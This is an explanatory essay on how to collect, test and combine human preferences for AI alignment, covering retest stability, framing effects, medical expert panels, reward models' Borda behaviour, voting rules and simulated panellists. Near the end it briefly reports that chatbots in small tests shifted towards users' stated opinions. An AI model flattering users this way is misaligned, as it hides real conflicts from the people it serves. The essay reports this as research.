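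*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a check on whether ordinary preference data holds over time. Participants compared two chatbot answers to questions they had really asked, where one answer used personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons and chose the same answer in 51 (68%). If we treat the comparisons as independent, the 95% interval is 57% to 77%, but with only ten people the real uncertainty is larger. A rater who held a fixed view and reported it correctly 80% of the time would also repeat her earlier choice 68% of the time.

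Participants repeated their choice 74% of the time if they had first called the answer "much better", and 59% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore kept only the strong preferences for building and testing their model. This is reasonable for predicting clear preferences, but a developer looking for switching points can't discard the slight ones, because a person's preference is slight at a switching point.

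Steadier results are possible when the judgement is simpler. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. When they later saw the same pairs in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Different annotators agreed with each other much less, especially about similarity in meaning, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). We can't subtract one result from the other, because "within one point" is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, but together they suggest that the annotators had lasting differences in how they judged similarity.

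Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for such differences directly. Four annotators had labelled how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and explained each label. The team trained software to identify who had written each label and explanation. It was right 57% of the time when given a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time when given the average of 50 annotations by the same person.

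Many answers from the same person can reveal a consistent pattern that is hard to see in a single answer, which supports asking each panel member about several cases. But the software also picked up writing habits, such as how long an annotator's explanations were, and a person can have a recognisable style without having unusual values. Chen and colleagues also did not ask the annotators to label the same sentences again later, so the patterns were stable across items but not necessarily over time.

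### Whether a shift after discussion lasts

Panel members may change their answers after a discussion and then change them back at home. In September 2019, James Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to Texas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Some opinions changed a lot over the weekend. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country legally, for example, fell from 79% to 40%.

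About a year later, the researchers surveyed the participants and a control group again. They reported in 2024 that the two groups differed significantly in how they had intended to vote and how they actually voted in the 2020 election. They attributed this to a lasting rise in participants' civic engagement, meaning their interest and activity in politics.

This shows that a weekend's deliberation can have some effect a year later, but an effect on voting and engagement doesn't show that changes in policy opinions lasted. A Republican who now follows the news more closely could easily have returned to his old view on immigration. The control group was essential because a pandemic and an election campaign in between could have changed anybody's opinions.

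For the home assistant, the organiser would have to ask for the switching point itself again. If the member at 90% drops to 60% after the discussion and is back at 80% six months later, two-thirds of the shift has gone. However, he may just have forgotten that the relative has a key and lives ten minutes away. The organiser could test this by reminding half the members of the facts before asking again. If the reminded members stay near 60% while the others drift back, the others have forgotten the facts rather than changed their minds, and the developer can reasonably keep using the informed answer.

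### Rewording the question

The rewording test is easy to get wrong. Most experiments on wording give each version to a different group. Suppose 60% of the first group approve of the alert and 50% of the second do. At least 10% of people must be sensitive to the wording, but the figure could be as high as 90%, if 50% would approve only under the first version and 40% only under the second. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such designs can't show how far wording affects moral judgements, so they gave both versions to the same people.

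Differences in the type of question may matter even more than differences in wording. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this in 1971 with pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet, but when asked to price each one, they often put a higher price on the riskier bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that someone pricing a bet starts from the amount they could win and adjusts too little for the odds. Someone choosing between the bets pays more attention to the chance of winning. They later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

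Moral judgements can reverse in a similar way. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues used sacrificial dilemmas in six studies with 719 people in total. They found that people's views on which of two actions is more moral can depend on whether they judge the actions together or separately, and on the kind of answer the researchers request. A home-assistant panel might therefore prefer the alert to silence in a direct comparison but rate silence higher when each option appears alone. Neither result would be a recording error, and asking the same question again next month would not reveal the conflict.

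### Preferences built when someone asks

These reversals led Slovic, Lichtenstein and others to the theory that people often form a preference only when asked, out of whatever the question brings to mind, rather than reporting one they already had. Few people have ever considered how likely an illness must be before a machine may contact a stranger's nephew, so they would have to come up with a switching point on the spot.

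In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly everyone would pay more for the keyboard than for a trackball. An irrelevant number had strongly influenced how much the students offered, but the relative values they gave the products were still orderly. Ariely and his colleagues called this "coherent arbitrariness".

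The students knew the shops' prices for such things only roughly, so the researchers also tested an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. They played it to people through headphones, then asked one group whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. Then they asked both groups how much they would need to be paid to hear it for 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 10-cent group wanted about 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group about 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between the groups persisted over repeated rounds.

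The usual size of such effects is less clear. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and reported in 2014 that the starting figure had a smaller effect, one that could have been due to chance. People may also resist a number more easily when it is obviously arbitrary, like a social security number, than when it looks like a hint.

Switching points can look reliable even when the starting point has biased them. If a staircase always opens with a 50% chance of illness, that figure might pull everyone's answers towards the middle. It would have the same effect on members who repeated the staircase a month later, and on a new panel. Retest agreement would be high, the two panels would agree, and each person's answers to related cases would be consistent. The organiser would have to vary the starting point to detect the bias.

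### Whether reflection makes a preference worth using

Under this theory, a constructed preference can still be useful. In 1993 Slovic, Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory proposed that people who survey the public about the value of nature should work like architects instead of archaeologists. If people have no finished value to uncover, the surveyor can help them build one they can defend, by breaking the question into parts and letting them think through each. On this view, a switching point is worth using if the member has considered both kinds of error, seen what her figure implies and still endorses it.

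Keswani and colleagues found that about half of their 404 participants gave relatively stable answers to repeated pairs, and that these people tended to rely increasingly on the features that mattered most to them. They may have simplified their approach as they worked out what they cared about, in which case a developer should prefer their later answers. But they may also have taken shortcuts because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone don't show which happened, and they call for data on people's reasons.

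The harder objection is that reflection might only make an arbitrary starting point feel settled. People in the noise experiment answered consistently after their first answer, but the overall level of their answers was arbitrary. An organiser could test for this by asking half the members first about a 10% chance of illness and the other half about a 70% chance, then letting both groups reflect and revise. If the groups begin with average thresholds of 20% and 45% and end at 30% and 33%, reflection has removed most of the influence of the starting point. If they end at 21% and 44%, members may be confident in their answers, but the developer has no good reason to favour one group's threshold over the other's.

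### Related cases

Consistency is harder to define when the case changes, because a different answer may be reasonable. In a 2024 paper, for example, the economists Roland Bénabou, Armin Falk and Luca Henkel had students make choices with real consequences, including a version of the trolley problem in which a participant could redirect charitable donations to save three lives instead of one. Depending on the task, between 20% and 44% of participants put a rule, such as not lying, ahead of the better outcome. But participants who did so in one task did not reliably do so in another, and the economists found no evidence of stable moral types.

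One of the evaluators, Valerio Capraro, replied that there are many moral rules and people can hold some firmly without holding the rest, so somebody who never lies but readily redirects donations isn't being inconsistent. David Reinstein, who managed the evaluation, also doubted that the games tested what they were meant to. Lying in one of them seemed to him more like bluffing at poker than telling a serious lie.

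A panel organiser should therefore work out in advance which answers would fit a member's reasons. If a member switches at 30% because the relative can arrive quickly, her switching point should rise when he lives far away. If she says the user's age is irrelevant, her switching point should stay the same for a younger user. Only an answer that conflicts with her stated reasons would count against her, and even then the organiser should ask about it, since she may have a reason she forgot to mention.

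Using a statistical model to fill in the cases a person has not judged can also easily exaggerate that person's inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time on average. When the team simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule, two models of the same simulated participant still agreed only 89% of the time. More than half of the apparent instability could therefore have come from fitting a model to limited data.

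### Medical panels that others can repeat

Even if people's answers never change, a small panel's threshold depends heavily on who is on it. Suppose members are drawn at random from a population split equally among people with switching points of 5%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The median of a five-member panel is 30% only 37% of the time, 10% or lower 32% of the time, and 60% or higher another 32%. With 25 members, the median is 30% about 69% of the time, and with 101 members, about 96%. Panels may differ even more if members talk before answering, because each panel has its own discussion.

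The best evidence on whether real panels agree comes from medicine. Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method in the 1980s to decide when a procedure such as heart surgery is worth performing.

1. The organisers review the medical evidence and write a long list of scenarios, each describing a type of patient in detail.
2. Panel members, typically nine doctors from different specialties, read the review and privately rate the procedure for each scenario from 1 to 9. A 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, a 5 that they are about equal, and a 9 that the benefits greatly outweigh the harms. Members ignore the cost.
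3. The panel meets. Each member sees their own ratings beside an anonymous summary of everyone's, and a moderator leads a discussion that concentrates on the scenarios where ratings differed. The panel can also clarify a scenario that members had read in different ways.
4. Members privately rate every scenario again. Nobody presses them to reach a consensus.

The organisers then use a fixed rule to classify each procedure. On a panel of nine, disagreement means that at least three members rated the procedure 1 to 3 and at least three rated it 7 to 9. If there is no disagreement, they classify a procedure with a median rating of 7 to 9 as appropriate and one with a median of 1 to 3 as inappropriate. They classify all other procedures as uncertain. These invented ratings show how the rule works.

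| Nine ratings | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | Appropriate |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Uncertain, because members disagree |
| 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | Uncertain, because members agree that it is a close call |

This is much closer to a switching point than most preference data, because the scale has a meaningful middle and the scenarios vary in features such as disease severity. For the home assistant, a member's switching point would be the probability of illness at which her ratings cross 5, much as they would cross zero on CoVal's scale.

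In 1998 Paul Shekelle and his colleagues published a direct test of whether a new panel would reach the same conclusions. They set up three panels of nine for a group of heart procedures called coronary revascularisation, and another three for hysterectomy. They chose members by stratified random sampling from experts nominated by medical societies, and each panel rated the same scenarios independently.

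Any two of the heart panels agreed on whether the procedure was inappropriate in 94% to 96% of scenarios, and any two of the hysterectomy panels agreed in 70% to 88%. Shekelle and his colleagues also reported kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was only 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels.

Kappa can be so low even when the panels agree 95% of the time because they considered few of the heart scenarios inappropriate. If two panels each called a random 5% of scenarios inappropriate, they would still agree on about 90% of the list. Kappa was higher, at 0.83, for the heart panels' judgments of when the procedure was necessary.

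When the researchers applied each panel's ratings to real patients' records, the share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, meaning it was about twice as high under one panel's ratings as under another's. The share classed as necessary varied by only 20%. Two home-assistant panels could similarly agree on nearly every scenario, yet their ratings could lead to very different numbers of alerts if the few scenarios they disagreed about were common in real homes.

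The doctors on these panels also had a lot in common, including their training and the review of the evidence. Panels from different countries have differed more. A British panel in the 1980s, for example, was considerably stricter than an American one about when patients should have heart surgery. Lay people judging an unfamiliar trade-off between privacy and health might well agree less than American heart specialists did. A developer could test this fairly easily by randomly dividing the recruits into two panels, keeping them apart, and comparing how many alerts each panel's threshold would send to the same set of users.

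## When one panel answer hides disagreement

Two panels can also have the same average threshold even when no member of one agrees with any member of the other. Suppose all ten members of panel A would approve of the home assistant's alert once the chance of illness reaches about 50%. In panel B, five members would approve once it reaches 10%, and the other five only once it reaches 90%. Both panels average 50%, although nobody in panel B thinks 50% is right.

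With a threshold of 50%, the assistant does what panel A wants except when the chance of illness is very close to 50%. In panel B, five members want the alert and five don't whenever the chance is between 10% and 90%. A threshold of 20%, 50% or 80% would therefore disappoint half the panel in every case in that range, so counting votes gives the developer no reason to prefer one threshold to another.

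### The choice of unit

The organiser could also average the ratios of harm to benefit implied by the switching points. In panel B these are 1/9 for the members at 10% and 9 for those at 90%, so the average is (5 × 1/9 + 5 × 9) / 10 = 4.56. As a probability this is 4.56 / (1 + 4.56) = 0.82, so the threshold rises from 50% to 82% even though the members' answers are the same. Averaging the ratios of benefit to harm instead gives a threshold of 18%.

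| What the organiser averages | Panel A's threshold | Panel B's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Switching points | 50% | 50% |
| Harm of a needless alert ÷ benefit of a justified one | 50% | 82% |
| Benefit of a justified alert ÷ harm of a needless one | 50% | 18% |

If panel B's user is 30% likely to be ill, the assistant messages her nephew under the last method and stays silent under the other two.

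The arithmetic is correct each time, but the methods make different assumptions about how much the matter means to each member. A switching point can't show this because it is only a ratio. Averaging harm over benefit assumes that everyone values a justified alert equally. The members at 90% then mind a needless alert 81 times as much as the members at 10% do, so they dominate the result. Averaging benefit over harm assumes that everyone minds a needless alert equally, which gives the members at 10% the same advantage. Averaging the percentages assumes that harm and benefit add up to the same total for everyone. Nobody on the panel has said anything to support that assumption, even though it sounds fair.

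The median avoids this problem because changing the unit does not change the members' order. In the earlier panel of five, the median is 30% by any of these methods. But in panel B, any figure from 10% to 90% would serve as the median, and an eleventh member who agreed with either side would move the median to that side's figure.

### Consensus, wording and editing

A developer who has all ten numbers can at least see the split. But the disagreement often disappears before anyone writes the numbers down. If the organiser tells panel B to agree on a single threshold, members will probably compromise on a middle value, and the minutes will show a unanimous 50%.

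Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, warns that software that optimises for agreement can produce this kind of shallow consensus. He proposes that every group statement include at least one minority critique and a line naming the remaining conflicts. For panel B, the line might read, "We disagree about whether a one-in-ten chance of illness justifies breaking the user's confidence." The proposal is an untested design, but an organiser could adopt this part of it with almost no effort.

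Vague wording can also hide a split, as with the statement about "serious risk" that a Habermas Machine group could endorse unanimously. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how people who disagree deeply can still agree on abstract constitutional phrases such as "freedom of speech". This works fairly well for a country because courts later argue in public about what the phrases require. But an AI system given the phrase "serious risk" interprets it case by case, usually without anyone watching.

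Even when the wording of the criteria preserves disagreement, editing can remove it. An editor who wants a consistent list will tend to cut the conflicting criteria that record the disagreement, as happened in CoVal's core version.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Sometimes people really do agree on a verdict but not on the principles behind it. Judges who would never agree on a theory of liberty often agree on who should win a case, and on some fairly narrow reasons for it. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, considers this a strength because it lets people with different principles live together and show each other respect. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) applies the idea to AI, using a scheme taken from Sunstein in which decisions that people accept become fixed points and new cases follow by analogy.

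This model is attractive for a panel because the members could agree about particular alerts without first agreeing on what privacy is for. Suppose three members all approve of messaging the nephew when illness is 40% likely. One thinks the woman's health outweighs her privacy at that level of risk. Another thinks close family are entitled to know. The third thinks she consented when she gave the device his number.

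Now suppose the nephew is abroad, and the only person nearby is a neighbour whose number the assistant found in an old message. The woman is just as likely to be ill, but the neighbour isn't family and she never offered his number for this purpose. Only the first member still has a reason to approve. A developer who recorded three approvals without the reasons can't tell whether the neighbour's case resembles the nephew's, because that depends on which features matter, and the members never had to agree on that.

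Courts can hear new arguments when an old analogy fits a new case poorly. A trained model instead applies the pattern it learned to cases no panel has seen, and the developer may learn of this only from complaints.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) gives some idea of how often raters reach the same verdict for different reasons, though it compares a clinician with a language model instead of two people. Both judged whether a medical chatbot's replies were complete. When both called a reply incomplete, they had the same concern in only 24.6% of cases and entirely different concerns in 30.2%. Another language model judged whether the concerns matched, and a poor reply may leave out several things, so the clinician and the first model might have accepted each other's reasons in some of these cases.

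An experiment with simulated ethics panels shows how this might happen in a group. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's project had six language-model personas debate who should get scarce ventilators, then changed two of them and ran the debate again. Both panels voted 4–2 for the same policy, which ranked patients by prognosis and used a weighted lottery to break ties. In the first debate, some of the majority objected to taking a ventilator away from a patient. In the second, a new legal adviser argued that two of the rival policies risked breaking the law, and the nurse and the consequentialist changed sides. A change in the law might well break up the second majority but not the first. One run of each panel is little evidence about real committees, but an organiser who saw only the two votes would have mistaken them for a successful replication.

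A panel can also aim for what *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) calls "meta-consensus", in which members still disagree about what to do but share an understanding of why. Panel B could reach that without anyone moving from 10% or 90%, and the developer would learn more from it than from a compromise at 50%.

### Majority labels

Most preference datasets don't record disagreement between raters, let alone the reasons for it, because they have a single rater per example or keep only one combined label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples. Pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

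*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, by Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) of Makerere University in Uganda, examines the disagreement that majority labels hide. It uses HateXplain, a set of 20,148 online posts. Three raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about nearly half of the posts. On 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, raters disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. Raters may therefore rank posts by severity in much the same way but set different thresholds for hate speech, like panel members with different switching points.

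The raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 73% of the pairs who disagreed at this boundary, the two raters highlighted substantially overlapping words, so careless reading is probably not the main explanation. Still, three raters per post are too few to tell a firm minority view from a slip.

The team's classifier, trained on the majority labels, was right on 80% of the posts that raters agreed about and 58% of the disputed ones. Some of that drop is inevitable, because at least one of the three raters rejected the "right" answer to each disputed post. More worryingly, when the classifier was wrong about a post on the boundary, it was still 71% confident on average. The team then trained a model with a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged the outputs. Confidence in the wrong answers fell to about 50%, but accuracy on disputed posts also fell, to 54.5%.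 A moderation service could use the lower confidence to pass such posts to a person, but it would gain nothing if it had to decide automatically.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether chatbot responses were acceptable, with three people judging three responses to each of 107 prompts. Their opening example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by most of their raters, so a dataset with one winner per prompt would have discarded an acceptable response.

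The 79% figure mainly reflects how many responses participants found acceptable. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence that they held distinct points of view. Discarding an acceptable answer does little harm if the same people accept the winning one, but it does more harm when each answer suits a different group, as each threshold does in panel B.

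### One score for people with different standards

A developer might avoid majority labels by training a reward model on every rater's individual choices, but the model still gives each response a single score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what that score measures when raters judge by different standards. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed.

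With unlimited data and a free choice of score for every response, standard preference learning provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the scores rank responses in the same order as their actual win rates. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

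Suppose 100 raters rank three actions for the home assistant. Of these, 55 rank alerting the nephew first, asking the woman how she feels second, and staying silent last. The other 45 rank asking first, staying silent second, and alerting the nephew last.

| Action | Wins against the alert | Wins against asking | Wins against silence | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
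| Ask | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Silence | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Asking gets the highest score, although a majority prefers the alert to both asking and silence. If the developer had left silence off the list, the alert would have beaten asking 55 to 45. The outcome therefore depends on whether the list includes silence, which every rater considers worse than asking.

Asking first may well be the better policy, but the developer never chose the Borda rule and may not know that the training software applies it. Borda tends to favour responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable, which critics say benefits bland answers at the expense of distinctive ones. The winner can also change if the developer first replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which is a routine step. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the result is the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head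 contests each option wins. The alert wins two contests and asking wins one, so the same 100 raters now produce a model that favours the alert.

Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 55 who favour the alert falsely say that asking is worse than silence, asking falls to 45%, silence rises to 50%, and the alert wins with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which would matter most in a panel whose members know how the organiser will use their answers.

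The method can also fail a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from rich families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help poor students pay for college. To add numbers to their example, suppose 80 users each lose 1 point from seeing this information and 20 each gain 20 points. Showing it produces a net gain of 320 points, but the comparisons go 80 to 20 against it.

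Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with more data, no method can always recover people's average benefit from comparisons alone, because populations with different stakes can make identical choices. Asking people to rate how much each answer matters to them would supply the missing information, but it would also give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which the team warns could be dangerous.

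Ordinary preference learning is still useful in some cases. If raters share a standard and differ only through random error of a similar size on every response, the Borda order matches the order of average benefit. In real systems, though, one function has to score every response. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can lead some reward models to rank one response below another even when every rater prefers it. The proof covers a simplified kind of model and doesn't show how common the failure is.

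To address this problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the model estimate a range of scores for each response. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in estimated scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the team combined the two. The method thus detected the mixture of standards without anyone labelling it. A developer could use a wide range to flag a case for human review, but the range doesn't show who disagrees or why.

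A cheaper method is to give each rater a second, similar comparison. Like retesting, this helps distinguish a population of indifferent raters from one with two committed camps. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify which types of rater a population contains.

### Choosing a rule openly

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every way of training on several people's preferences amounts to a voting rule. A developer can't avoid using one, but can decide which one and publish the choice. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, offers many rules to choose from.

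*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank options A, B and C, and three voting rules produce different winners. C wins by Borda count. A wins by instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. B wins by ranked pairs, which compares options head to head. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so ranked pairs breaks the cycle by discarding the narrowest result, A over B.

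A new rule for combining rankings won't remove the difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with three or more options, every such rule breaks at least one of a few modest requirements. Two of these are that the group's order of A and B should depend only on how people rank A and B, and that no single person should dictate the result.

Switching points are easier to combine than rankings. If each member likes a threshold less the further it is from her own, no other threshold can beat the median in a majority vote, so the circle can't arise. This is a good argument for using the median when views cluster, but it doesn't help much with panel B, where every threshold from 10% to 90% ties.

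Developers could also ask people which rule they think is fair. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared adding up everyone's benefits with multiplying them (the Nash product). In one scenario, a health proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of two others. A second proposal would cut it by $51 for each group. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

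Participants strongly preferred the options with the larger product. The question may have encouraged this by asking for the "best compromise", which suggests an even division. The researchers also had to search for cases where the rules disagreed, which made up less than 1% of their simplest scenarios and about 17% of more varied ones. Multiplying has a practical advantage for a panel, because the organiser doesn't have to assume that one member's points are worth the same as another's. Doubling all of one member's figures doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. The organiser must still decide what counts as zero for each member. And no formula can produce a compromise between an alert and silence unless the list includes one, such as asking the woman first.

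### Keeping raters' answers apart

The simplest remedy is to publish every member's switching point, because an average and a standard deviation can hide how a panel is divided. A panel with five members at 30% and five at 70% has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points. A panel with eight members at 50%, one at 5% and one at 95% has the same mean and almost the same standard deviation, but it has a consensus with two dissenters rather than two camps. Xu and colleagues urge developers to release individual raters' answers, as the makers of HelpSteer2 did after first publishing only averages. The main risk is to privacy, since a panelist's age, town and opinions may together identify her. A developer could publish the switching points separately from the personal details, but outsiders then couldn't check whether a particular group had lost out.

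Individual answers also let a developer model each rater. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which software learns to predict how each person in a dataset would label a new item. The developer specifies a jury, for example six older people and six younger ones. The software repeatedly draws juries that fit this description, averages the predicted verdicts within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

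Jury learning makes the developer choose openly whose views count and by how much. Muhumuza and colleagues think it might do better than their own averaged outputs, but they couldn't test it because HateXplain lacks raters' demographic details. Jury learning alone doesn't solve panel B's problem. A jury with six seats for people like the members at 10% and six for people like those at 90% would average 50% in every draw. To see the split, the developer has to look at the individual predictions, which the system also displays. Those predictions require many labels from each person, and a wrong one attributes to a real person a judgment they wouldn't make.

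Value profiles are easier to inspect. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. On the four largest datasets, the descriptions gave over 70% of the improvement in prediction that the past ratings themselves gave.

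The profiles predicted ratings better than demographics did on every dataset that had both, except one on American political opinions, where party affiliation was very informative. Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into groups that shared a profile. On the DICES chatbot-safety ratings, two profiles kept 60% of the useful information, and eight did about as well as giving every rater their own profile. A developer could use such groups to check whether a panel has two camps or ten separate opinions. Grouping worked much worse on two other datasets, which covered hate speech and moral judgements.

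A profile is still a model's guess at why a panel member answered as she did, and a developer may store this description of her moral views without her ever having seen it. The organiser could show each member her profile and let her correct it. Like a values card, a profile wouldn't include her switching point, so the organiser would have to add it.

### Simulated panellists

All these methods need a lot of answers from a lot of people, so some researchers use language models to supply them, usually by giving a model a description of a person and asking it to answer as that person would. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which simulated samples matched human averages, and other work in which they predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. But it also cites evidence that simulated answers vary too little, which is a serious fault in a method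 for finding disagreement.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers with real ones from the World Values Survey, an international poll. The simulated answers varied less on every question, and on average kept only 23% or 24% of the real standard deviation, depending on the method. On homosexuality, a well-known subject of dispute in Singapore, they kept about two-thirds or more. Models may therefore reproduce well-known disagreements better than obscure ones, such as when a speaker should message a nephew, which few people have argued about in public.

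Panel B has a standard deviation of 40 points. If a simulation kept 24% of that spread, five members would switch at about 40% and five at about 60%. The average would be right, but the developer would wrongly conclude that panel B was similar to panel A.

Models can also fail to match the spread of human answers on a familiar topic. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an unpublished 2010 experiment about buying instant noodles in South Korea, which the models had probably never seen in training. The models reproduced the differences between conditions fairly well. But for the number of packs people bought, a crude baseline that used the overall human distribution for every condition matched the spread of human answers better than any model did.

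Simulated people also tend to be too consistent across questions, according to research reviewed in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026). A simulated privacy advocate might oppose every alert, whereas a real one might make an exception because her father had a stroke. Training on human feedback might cause this by making models' outputs less varied, though *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) stresses that nobody has shown that it does.

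Richer descriptions of people help make simulations of them more accurate. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites a study that based each simulated person on a two-hour interview. The simulations were 85% as accurate as people are at reproducing their own earlier answers. But an organiser who interviews each person for two hours could ask for their switching point directly.

Letting simulated members talk to each other adds further problems. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that, with some model families, a group can end up outside the range of its starting opinions. A simulated panel that began between 10% and 60% could in principle finish at 70%, which compromise would not produce. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), which had seven models from different companies judge computer code, concludes that a single round of debate erases disagreement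 that would have helped to catch mistakes. Simulated panels are therefore best for rehearsal, such as finding a confusing question or a missing argument before the real members arrive.

### Several defaults or one

When a panel is split, a developer may not need a single threshold. During setup, the home assistant could let the user choose between "tell my family early" (a 10% threshold) and "tell them only if it's nearly certain" (90%). Panel B's data support this design well, but panel A's give no reason for it. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could similarly list a small set of answers, chosen by voting rules to represent the voters.

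Researchers distinguish three versions of pluralism. A system can present the range of reasonable views in one response ("Overton" pluralism), let users steer it towards their own values, or vary its responses in proportion to the views in a population. The last approach makes some sense for a chatbot that answers the same essay question thousands of times, but it would be hard to justify to a nephew that an assistant chose at random whether to call him.

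*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) adds that a system can reflect many views across its users and still give each user only her own. In small tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's stated opinion. Such an assistant might agree with the woman that her nephew shouldn't interfere, then agree with the nephew that someone should have rung him. They would both feel heard without learning that their views conflicted.

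Separate defaults also stop working when people share a system. A couple with one assistant might have switching points of 10% and 90%, but the assistant must either send a message about their household or not. Many users never open the settings, so the developer's default decides for them. A user who is already confused can't choose a threshold when one is needed. With a single rule, relatives also know what to expect, and users with the same symptoms get the same treatment.

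Courts also have to issue one binding ruling, but judges who disagree can publish dissents. Xu and colleagues recommend the same practice for AI systems that have to act one way. If the developer settled on 50% for panel B, the record would include the fact that five members wanted 10% and five wanted 90%, their reasons, and who chose 50%. Recording dissents is little comfort to members who think the assistant will now act wrongly in many homes. But it stops the developer from claiming that the panel agreed, and it shows what to reconsider later. If the members who wanted 90% feared that relatives would start turning up uninvited after every alert, and users begin to complain about that, the developer will know to revisit that objection.
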